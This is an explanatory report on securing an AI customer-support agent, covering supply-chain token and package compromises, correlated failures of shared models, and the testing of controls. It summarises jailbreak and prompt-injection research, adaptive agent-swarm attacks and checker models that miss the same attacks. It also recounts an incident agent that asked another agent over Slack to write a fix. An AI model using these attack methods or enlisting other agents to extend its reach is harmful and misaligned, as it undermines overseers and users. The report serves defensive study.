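On 26 August 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many firms' Salesforce accounts, starting on 8 August. On 28 August, Google added that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to access a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Google said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, which is again a count of organisations exposed.

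The attackers used valid bearer tokens, stolen from the supplier, to get into Salesforce and Google Workspace without breaking into either service. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, later found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and had then reached Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens from there.

The Salesforce records included support tickets, and the attackers searched them for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted in. Cloudflare, one of the affected firms, found 104 of its own access tokens in the exposed data. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse. The support company's helpdesk vendor stores the same kind of text. The company could automatically blank out anything resembling a key in incoming tickets, which would make a future theft from the vendor less useful.

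### Keys that survived the clean-up

Trivy's maintainers and LiteLLM both knew about a leak well before the attack it led to. Both had begun replacing credentials, but the work was incomplete in different ways.

Trivy's team replaced its credentials over a few days, and according to Mondoo, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as they appeared. Suppose an attacker holds two keys, one for publishing releases and one for reading the store where the pipeline keeps its secrets. On Monday, the engineers replace the publishing key and put the new one in the store. On Tuesday, the attacker uses the store key, which still works, to copy the new publishing key. On Wednesday, the engineers replace the store key too, but the attacker can still publish releases with the copied key.

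The engineers can avoid this by cancelling both old keys before creating any new ones. They can't release anything in the meantime, which is presumably why teams prefer to replace one key at a time. LiteLLM accepted that interruption in October when it suspected that attackers had access to GitHub accounts. It removed every member from its organisation except one account that it was confident they hadn't touched.

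LiteLLM's earlier, simpler mistake was not checking that a master key listed for revocation had stopped working. Trying the old key would have taken a minute. The support company should do this as the last step of every key replacement, and close the task only when the old key fails.

Customers can repeat Trivy's mistake on their own machines. The October malware runs whenever Python starts, so an engineer who creates new keys on an infected machine may expose them to the attacker. Uninstalling the package with Python's normal tool also restarts the malware. LiteLLM recommends deleting the malicious files, ideally by rebuilding the whole environment, before replacing the keys.

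Compromises like these are harder to respond to when details come out slowly. Aqua Security published its first detailed post on 22 March, two days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. In *Trivy Act IV*, a critical reading of Aqua's account, Robert (2026) argues that the first advisories came out quickly but a useful level of detail arrived only thirteen days after the attack of 19 March. A project that had run Trivy in that period had to assume the scanner had read every secret it could access, and replace them all without waiting for the full details.

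### The same five controls in each attack

The table shows what five common controls would have done. Some were up to the supplier and others to the customer, and this difference matters a good deal.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned versions | Would have stopped it, at LiteLLM or at the customer | Would have protected the customer | No effect: customers installed nothing |
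| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have stopped the upload | No effect: LiteLLM already used them | No effect: the attackers published nothing |
| Outgoing-traffic rules | Would have blocked the theft of keys by the known route | The same | No effect: the data left from Salesforce |
| Narrow scopes | Could have stopped it at LiteLLM; smaller loss for the customer | The same | Smaller loss for the customer |
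| Source-address limits | Would have blocked some later use of stolen keys | The same, but less reliably | Would have protected the customer |

**Pinned versions.** In March, anyone who stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6 or earlier was safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. In October the official image was itself malicious, and anyone who requested the "latest" or "main-stable" tag received it. Only pinning to an exact version or, better, a hash would have protected users both times.

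Version pins seem to have protected many users in October. Socket, another security firm, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or about 235,000 in the period when the malicious version was on PyPI. If the rate that day was normal and the two counts are comparable, the 49,000 downloads of the malicious version were about a fifth of the total, and the rest were of older versions.

A company that pins its package versions still has to update eventually, and could do so while a malicious version is available. One way to reduce this risk is to wait before installing new releases. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese firm, runs a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, and says that none of its users were harmed in October, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). The firm is describing its own product, but the claim is credible because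 PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours both times.

A three-day wait works partly because other people install the package first and are harmed, and partly because security firms inspect new packages without installing them in production. Sonatype says its automated tools blocked the March versions within seconds. The wait also delays security fixes, so the support company needs a way to let an urgent fix through after a person has looked at it.

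If the publishing credential stolen from LiteLLM's pipeline had been short-lived, it would probably have expired before the attacker uploaded to PyPI. Short-lived credentials didn't stop the October attack, in which the attacker compromised people who were allowed to start a release. The pipeline then obtained its own valid credential and signed the result, so the attacker didn't need to steal one.

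The signature was therefore genuine, but it proved only which pipeline had signed the image. A careful customer could still have caught the attack from the container image's build record, which gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real project, "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names exactly would have rejected the image, though a person would quite likely have missed the difference. Comparing the PyPI package with the public source code could also have revealed the tampering, because the package contained three files that the source did not.

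In November LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key. This leaves attackers one less thing to steal, but it wouldn't have prevented October's release either.

**Outgoing traffic.** If the support company's gateway may connect only to the model developer, malware on it can collect the keys but can't send them to the attacker's address. This limit is perhaps the most useful of the five for a company that has already installed a bad package. It is harder to apply to developers' laptops and build machines, which need to reach much more of the internet. It didn't help Drift's customers, because their data went from Salesforce to the attackers without passing through the customers' own networks.

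Narrow permissions could have stopped two of these attacks at the supplier. Trivy didn't need LiteLLM's publishing keys to scan code, and the agent platform didn't need an owner's token to propose changes.

The size of a customer's loss depends on the scopes of the stolen credentials. The October malware searched LiteLLM's database for the keys to model services. If the support company keeps only its model key in the gateway, it has to replace that key and check one bill, but if the gateway also holds the database password, the company has to find out whether anyone read 200,000 customer records. With Drift, a token that could only add new sales leads could not have exported old support tickets. A customer can restrict a token this way only if the vendor's product will accept it.

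Okta, which sells login software, used Drift but lost nothing. The attackers tried to use Okta's token, but Okta had set Salesforce to accept it only from certain internet addresses, and the attackers were connecting from a different one. This restriction works if the vendor uses a fixed set of addresses and the attackers can't connect from inside the vendor's systems.

A similar rule on the cloud keys stolen through LiteLLM would have stopped an attacker from trying them elsewhere. The rule is weaker against the October version, which also let the attacker run new code on infected machines, because requests from those machines come from the customer's own address.

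Several organisations avoided harm without any of the five because they didn't share the compromised component. Aqua Security's commercial products run on a separate platform that never incorporated the malicious version of Trivy, according to a company statement covered by TechNadu (2026). LiteLLM's paying customers who used its private release were unaffected in October. LiteLLM itself had been unaffected in May, when attackers published a malicious version of a package from the model developer Mistral, because it connects to Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package. These cases illustrate Saltzer and Schroeder's old advice to minimise shared mechanisms, and a company gives up nothing by following it when it doesn't need the package.

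### A firm's own loss and everyone else's

If the support company had pinned its gateway, kept only one key there and restricted outgoing traffic before October, it would have lost at most one model key. Every customer that had taken none of these steps would still have received the malicious version at the same moment. The support company couldn't have revoked LiteLLM's master key or limited the owner's token, and it had no way of knowing that either existed.

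A vendor compromise also affects careful customers. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens for all of its customers. Even those whose data nobody had touched, such as Okta, lost the connection.

A firm's own controls can reduce its loss, but they can't keep a supplier's failure from reaching all the supplier's customers at once. However, attackers target suppliers because one break-in can give them access to many customers. If most customers limited that access, attackers would gain much less from the break-in, and fewer would try.

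In a hypothetical example, a supplier has 2,500 customers and the attack costs €1 million to carry out. The attacker makes €10,000 from each customer with broad permissions and €100 from each with narrow ones.

| Customers with narrow permissions | Attacker's income |
| --- | --- |
| None | €25 million |
| 80% | €5.2 million |
| 97% | Just under €1 million |

The reply is right that tightening permissions reduces the total damage, which falls by almost four-fifths when 80% of customers do it. But it is much less effective as a deterrent, because the attack stays profitable until nearly all customers have tightened their permissions. Real customers also differ in value, and attackers might earn enough from a single large bank with broad permissions to cover the cost of the whole operation. They could also move on to a supplier whose customers are less careful.

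I doubt that 97% of any supplier's customers will ever adjust their own settings, but they might not have to, because suppliers and platforms choose the defaults. If Salesforce had by default accepted a vendor's token only from IP addresses the vendor had registered, every firm that used Drift would have had the protection that Okta set up for itself.

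## Failures shared through common models and cloud services

The attackers who used LiteLLM and Drift needed stolen keys or tokens, and tighter permissions or address limits could have made many of those useless. A shared component can also cause harm without any theft. Access controls limit who can query the model but don't check whether its answers are right, so they would not catch a flaw in the language model behind the support agent. The agent would still present a valid certificate, the gateway would still send a valid key, and the answer would still come back over a listed connection from the right supplier.

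This can happen in four main ways:

| What goes wrong | What the company's access checks record | Effect on agents that share the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has a flaw or a planted backdoor | Valid requests and replies | The same input misleads all of them |
| One attack works on many models | Valid requests and replies | Moving some agents to another model may not protect them |
| The developer changes the model unannounced | The same model name as before | They all start behaving differently |
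| The provider has an outage or suspends the account | Errors or refusals from the provider | They all stop |

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give an invented example of a wrong result passing through authorised parts. An employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report. Different organisations run these parts, and each can usually see and control only its own. If hundreds of employers used the same classifier, they could all make this mistake without any of them seeing a pattern.

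### Ten agents on one model

Suppose a company runs ten agents, each with its own identity, permissions and segment, and each with an illustrative 2% chance of a serious failure in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 quadrillion.

Now suppose that half of each agent's 2% chance of failure comes from a model that all ten agents share. The model has a 1% chance of failing, which would make all ten fail at once. Each agent also has about a 1.01% chance of failing by itself, so its total chance of failure is still 2%.

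```
P(all ten fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101^10 ≈ 0.01
```

| | Independent agents | Agents with a shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given agent fails | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failures a month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one agent fails | 18.3% | 10.6% |
| All ten fail | About 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1% |

The shared model does not change the average number of failures, but it makes a month with no failures more likely. A company that judges its agents by how often something goes wrong would therefore think the shared model was an improvement. It would be slow to discover otherwise from its records, because a failure with a 1% chance each month has an 89% chance of not happening in a given year.

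Better segmentation barely affects the chance that all ten agents fail together, shown in the last row. If the company made each agent's own failures ten times rarer, the chance that a given agent fails would drop from 2% to about 1.1%, but the chance that all ten fail would stay at 1%. Narrow permissions would still limit how much damage each agent can do.

### A checker that misses the same attacks

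The same problem affects a company that uses one model to check another. Suppose an agent and a checking model each miss 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the agent. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If their mistakes overlap and the checker misses 60 of the 100, 6% succeed, even though the checker still misses 10% of attacks overall.

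```
joint miss rate = agent's miss rate × share of those misses that the checker also misses
independent:  0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01
correlated:   0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06
```

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. One that misses 20% of all attacks, and also 20% of those that fool the agent, would let only 2% of all attacks through. To choose between checkers, the company needs to know how each performs on attacks that have already fooled the agent, which an overall score may not show.

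### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The 60% in that example is an assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured a related rate, which is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They compared pairs of models using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another.

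| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how likely a checker is to miss an agent's mistake. But it does show that different models' mistakes are often alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

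Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on HELM, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. A firm that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that tend to make the same errors.

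Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders scored models weaker than themselves too highly, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. A model that reviews the support agent's replies has the same weakness.

Two studies from 2026 point in the same direction. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across four different model families, the correlation was 0.40. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

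```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)
```

By this measure, ten agents on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents that are only as correlated as agents on different models are equivalent to about 2.2. Using different models helps, but it still provides much less diversity than the number of agents suggests. The ten-agent market got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

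*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Forecasting errors can also correlate when no forecaster has made a mistake. If three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss.

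Jo (2026) argues more broadly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, so the result depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers include. On a question with one very tempting wrong answer, for example, people would also agree more often than if they guessed at random. The baseline in the HELM results is therefore probably too low, and some of the excess agreement reflects hard questions instead of shared flaws.

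The cause matters less to a company worried about joint failures, because both models miss the hard case whatever the reason. The larger gap in the evidence is that these studies used exam and forecasting questions, not malicious tickets. They give good reason to doubt that two models fail independently, but a company cannot use them to estimate whether its checker will miss 20% or 60% of the attacks that fool its agent.

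### Attacks that carry over between models

Attacks developed on one model can also work on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to search for strings of odd-looking text that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they could not see. When they tried several strings per request, they succeeded on about 87% of requests with GPT-3.5, 66% with PaLM 2 and roughly half with GPT-4, but only 2% with Claude 2.

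All of those models are now old, and the attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The study's method is still useful because an attacker can practise on a downloaded model without any provider noticing. The study also suggests one reason why attacks transfer, which is that one of the open models was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

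*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public competition that tested prompt injection on agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Successful attacks often worked on other models and tasks. Participants chose what to try, so the success rate doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against an ordinary support desk.

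The 2023 results also varied widely between models. Claude 2 resisted nearly all the strings that worked on its competitors, so a second model can block a particular attack, but the company can't assume that it will. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

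### A different model under the same name

When a developer replaces a hosted model, a company's prompts and filters may not suit the new one. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the company can undo changes to its own parts of the system, but can't bring back a model that the developer no longer serves.

The best-known report of such a change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4 had become much worse at telling whether a number was prime. Their first test contained only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could get nearly everything right or wrong on such a test by always giving the same answer, and argued that GPT-4's behavior had changed, not its ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added non-primes, and the revised test gave the widely quoted fall from 84% to 51%.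 A model that always answered "not prime" would score 50% on an even mix of primes and non-primes.

The report is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 got worse at mathematics, but a change in a model's behavior can still break a customer's software. Customers could select the earlier version for a limited time, contrary to what Cesarano and Monperrus write, because OpenAI offered dated versions through its programming interface.

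Even a dated model version can behave differently if the software that serves it changes. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes three faults that made some Claude responses worse in August and early September of that year. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use, and a routine change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's tests had not caught the problem. Customers' model names and keys stayed the same, so their access logs would have looked normal.

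### Outages and withdrawn access

On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' automated system for managing internet addresses left a database service in its Virginia region without a working address. According to Amazon, the database service recovered in about three hours, but services that depended on it took more than 14 hours in total to return to normal. The outage affected firms including Snapchat, Signal and the AI search company Perplexity.

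If the company received, for example, 500 tickets spread evenly over 24 hours, about 290 would arrive during a 14-hour outage, and answering them by hand at six minutes each would take about 29 hours of staff time. If the authorisation server runs in the same cloud region, the outage could also prevent other agents from getting new tokens, even when their models are still available. The company shouldn't let engineers switch off access checks to restore service. It can instead run a second authorisation server in another region.

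A provider can also cut off a customer deliberately. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, said that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other firms that hosted Claude and warned users of possible shortages. Direct access returned in July, after a different firm agreed to buy Windsurf. Better security at Windsurf would not have prevented the interruption.

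### Many customers, few suppliers

Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can therefore affect several sectors at once. Deployed models are also hard to repair, because the repair can disrupt the applications that depend on them.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to measure who depends on whom in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Their map, published in November, draws on over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents, from which a language model extracted relationships such as investments, partnerships and the supply of services. Among the 3,677 companies in their main measure of concentration, the best-connected 10% accounted for 80% of the relationships.

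| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Number of equal companies that would give the same concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All company ties | 3,677 | 51 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 |

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic also have the most ties between clusters of closely connected organisations, so a failure at one of them could spread beyond its own cluster.

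These figures count publicly reported ties, not market share or traffic. The search began with 36 large model providers and relied mainly on English-language sources, so it tends to find ties to well-known companies. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Their measures give conflicting results on whether concentration is rising over time, though they conclude that it is. The share held by the top 10% has risen, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration, which indicates that concentration is falling.

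Each company can have good reasons to choose the same supplier as everyone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses employers who choose between their own judgement and a shared ranking algorithm that is more accurate. Each employer can do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the others do, yet all of them can end up worse off than if none had used it (a result also summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). After one employer hires the top candidate, the next chooses from the rest using the same ranking, with the same errors, instead of assessing those candidates independently.

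Support desks have a similar incentive, because each company gains from using the best model and bears only a small part of the harm when that model fails at thousands of companies at once. The result doesn't apply to them directly, because they don't compete for one pool of candidates.

### Comparing the remedies

None of the usual remedies covers all four problems equally well:

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
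| --- | --- | --- |
| Second model provider | Outages and suspensions | May share a cloud or a weakness with the first |
| Version pinning | Unannounced replacement of the model | Ends when the provider retires the version |
| Staged updates | A bad new version | Needs both versions to be available |
| Non-AI fallback | Any failure that somebody notices | Slower, and needs trained staff |
| Independent checks | Wrong actions that break a clear rule | Cannot judge most free text |
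| Oversight of critical suppliers | Risks that no single customer can see | Slow, and mostly limited to certain sectors |

The gateway makes it technically simple to send requests to a second provider, but making the agent work well there takes longer because applications come to depend on one model's quirks. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how expensive it can be to move such an application and criticises AI supply chains for their lack of redundancy. The support company would need a separate set of prompts and tests for the second model, and would have to update both sets whenever its refund policy changed.

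The second provider may also depend on the first one's cloud. The map by Cen and colleagues includes public reports of Google supplying services to Anthropic and of OpenAI offering its models through Google Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI also use other clouds, so the company has to ask which cloud would handle its requests. If many firms choose the same backup, it may be overloaded when they all need it.

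A pinned version gives the company time to test the next one. It can then send 5% of tickets, or 25 a day, to the new model and have staff read the replies. If the new model mishandles 4% of tickets, the company has a 98% chance of seeing at least one bad reply within four days. If it had switched all tickets at once, it would have sent about 80 bad replies in that time. A staged update does not help when the provider changes the serving software for all customers at once. Cesarano and Monperrus propose contracts that bind a provider to a cryptographically identified version, but a small customer can hardly insist on one.

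A non-AI fallback is the most broadly useful remedy, because staff with access to the helpdesk can answer tickets whatever has happened to the model. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, discusses a similar customer-service assistant at a financial firm. The firm can survive losing the assistant if it keeps enough trained staff to take over, but it may be tempted to cut them because the assistant works so well. A fallback that exists only in a document, Shelby argues, "is not a control", and firms should practise using it. The support company could switch off its agent for two hours every quarter and measure how long the queue gets.

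The company also has to notice when it needs the fallback. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how wrong a system may be before it counts as failed. For example, the company could switch to staff if more than two replies in 50 are seriously wrong when it reruns its old tickets.

Ordinary code has an advantage over a second model as an independent check. Code that compares the telephone numbers in an email with a trusted list does not share the language model's weaknesses, so it works no matter which model wrote the email. It can still fail if the list is outdated, for example, and it can't tell whether a reply is misleading, so a model or a person still has to judge that.

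Regulators can learn about some shared dependencies that customers can't see. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors can oversee technology suppliers that are critical to banks and insurers. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The United Kingdom has a similar regime for critical third parties, but in July 2026 Shelby still described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as anticipated. Under such regimes, regulators could ask a provider how many banks would stop working if one model failed. The regimes are designed to protect the financial system, so an ordinary support company benefits only indirectly.

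### When more suppliers add risk

Each additional supplier gives attackers more staff, servers and software to target. Suppose that each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a long outage and a separate 1% chance of leaking customers' data, and that suppliers fail independently.

| In one year | One supplier | Two suppliers, both in daily use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long outages at every supplier | 1% | 0.01% |
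| A leak from at least one supplier | 1% | 1.99% |

A second supplier makes a complete loss of service much less likely, and the chance is lower still because two long outages would have to overlap. But it almost doubles the chance of a leak, because a failure at either supplier is enough to cause one. With three weaker suppliers that each have a 4% chance of leaking data, the chance of at least one leak is 11.5%. A company that mainly fears losing customer data may therefore be safer with one strong supplier than with several weak ones. A large provider can also afford security specialists that a small one can't.

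This argument is persuasive for a single company choosing where to send its tickets, but less so for a whole economy. If 10,000 companies all choose the same provider because it is the safest, each lowers its own risk, but they can all fail on the same day. Banks and hospitals would then be looking for alternatives at the same time.

The support company can get most of the benefit of a second supplier by keeping it in reserve. It can test the second model with made-up tickets and send it real customer data only during an outage, so a leak at that supplier would expose at most the tickets from the outage. The company should store the reserve supplier's key outside the gateway until it needs the key, so an attacker who takes over the gateway doesn't get both keys.

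## Testing the controls and choosing what to do first

A reserve model provider is useful only if the switch to it works during an outage, and the company can't know that until it has tried switching. Its other controls need testing too, because a network diagram and an access policy can look correct while the running system does something else. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, advises companies to ask their suppliers which controls they can show working today. A reviewer can ask the company's own engineers the same question.

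### Tests and passing results

The table gives one test for each main control around the support agent. The time limits are only examples, and the company should set its own before testing, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

| Control | Test | Passing result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | From inside the agent's container, try to reach the customer database directly, then an unlisted internet address | Both connections fail, and the log shows both attempts |
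| Least privilege | Use the token for ticket 4812 to request another customer's record | The database tool server refuses |
| Identity | Copy a working test token to a laptop outside the company and use it there | Every service rejects it from the laptop and still accepts it from the agent |
| Withdrawal | Cancel the agent's access while it is working and has emails waiting | No lookup or email succeeds more than 60 seconds later, including at the vendors |
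| Inventory | Name a package that nobody chose directly, and ask which systems use it | A full list within an hour, which matches a scan of the running containers |
| Logging | Pick a reply from last week and ask who looked up the customer | Within 15 minutes, staff can name the agent, the ticket and any employee it acted for |
| Fallback | Block the gateway's connection to the model developer for a working day | Staff answer urgent tickets within four hours, with all access checks still on |

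Some of these tests are easy to pass by accident. A forbidden connection also fails when the database is down, so the tester should make a permitted request at the same time and confirm that it succeeds. An expired token is rejected everywhere, so the identity test should use one that is still valid. A company that relies on ordinary bearer tokens should expect to fail that test, and needs sender-constrained tokens or address limits to pass.

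For outgoing traffic, Clinton wants a proxy that the agent's environment can neither reconfigure nor bypass, so the tester should try to switch it off from inside the container. He also recommends planning three ways to withdraw access: disabling every connection, removing one group's access, and blocking only the write actions on one connection. An engineer who can only disable every connection may hesitate to do it, so the company should time all three.

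The fallback test takes the most staff time. At six minutes a ticket, 500 tickets take 50 hours, or about a day's work for seven people. If the company has only three trained people, they can answer about 225 tickets in a day, and it has to decide in advance which customers will wait. A one-hour test would be a sensible start.

The company should repeat the tests when the model changes, even if nothing else does. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helped staff respond to security incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived, and asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the existing limits held. But tests based only on what the older model tended to do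 would have missed that the agent could get a fix written by asking another agent.

### What attack tests measure

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI staff tested an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated office. With the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, which the attackers had not used to develop them.

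That model is long out of date, but the gap still matters because when every attack on a fixed list fails, the reason may simply be that the list is old.

In a much larger public competition that followed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably do worse in a single attempt.

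Despite the 0.5% figure, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and an attacker needs to succeed in only one. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on the open model Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. If a company reuses these attacks to test an agent that runs on a closed model, the agent will very likely pass even if it is not secure. The researchers offer testing against their full benchmark on request.

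### Why a low average can still fail

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At 0.2% per ticket, an attacker who sends 500 malicious tickets has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts are not really independent, though, and measured results show the difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a benchmark based on injection attacks:

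| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. The 63% figure is therefore likely too high for an attacker who repeats similar attempts, but it could be too low for one who learns from each failure.

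Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested that kind of attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 AI agents, working in eight pairs, attack a model in 100 simulated scenarios. The agents saw how close each attempt had come, shared notes and copied each other's best ideas. Together they had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66% after 320.

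In that test, the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, they did not succeed in any scenario within 150 attempts. A good score can therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the company changes nothing.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini and had attackers attempt harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model may refuse an obviously harmful request more often, so the 34% failure rate shows how much persistence helps attackers but does not predict thefts from a support desk. The same paper reports that under 1% of the attacks carried over from the human competition succeeded against recent Gemini models.

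The same model can score very differently from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.5% in the competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100 on a benchmark with very strong attacks. Results also depend on the type of agent. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but attackers who had 200 attempts at an agent operating a screen succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A buyer should ask for results on agents that use tools, including the number of attempts and the safeguards used.

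The harm from each successful attack also matters. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A rare success at stealing and deleting files could do more harm than many successes at sending the email.

The company can use these rates to choose a model, but they don't measure what happens after an attack succeeds. To test that, it can replace the model in a test copy of the agent with a short script that always follows the attacker's instructions. The script requests a stranger's record, emails an outside address, asks for a refund and calls every tool it can find. If the tool servers refuse everything outside the ticket's policy, the company knows that those limits don't depend on the model. The script gives the same result every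 time, so a single failure reveals a fault.

This test does not cover harmful text inside permitted emails. The company can separately plant the false refund hotline in a test document and check that its code for comparing phone numbers blocks the reply.

### What the published frameworks offer

Three frameworks could help the company notice a control it has forgotten. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the announcement of a guide, describes three levels of maturity and an eight-phase plan that covers identity, permissions, sandboxes, input and output checks, and memory. OWASP's agentic list names ten risks and suggests remedies. NIST plans a series of control overlays, which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups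 of agents.

| Framework | What it asks for | What it rests on | Use for the support agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's guide | Controls in three tiers | Established security practice, without references | A checklist for engineers |
| OWASP's list | Remedies for ten risks | Incidents, demonstrations and expert review | A check for missing risks |
| NIST's overlays | Specific controls for each use | NIST's existing catalogue and public comments | None for agents yet |

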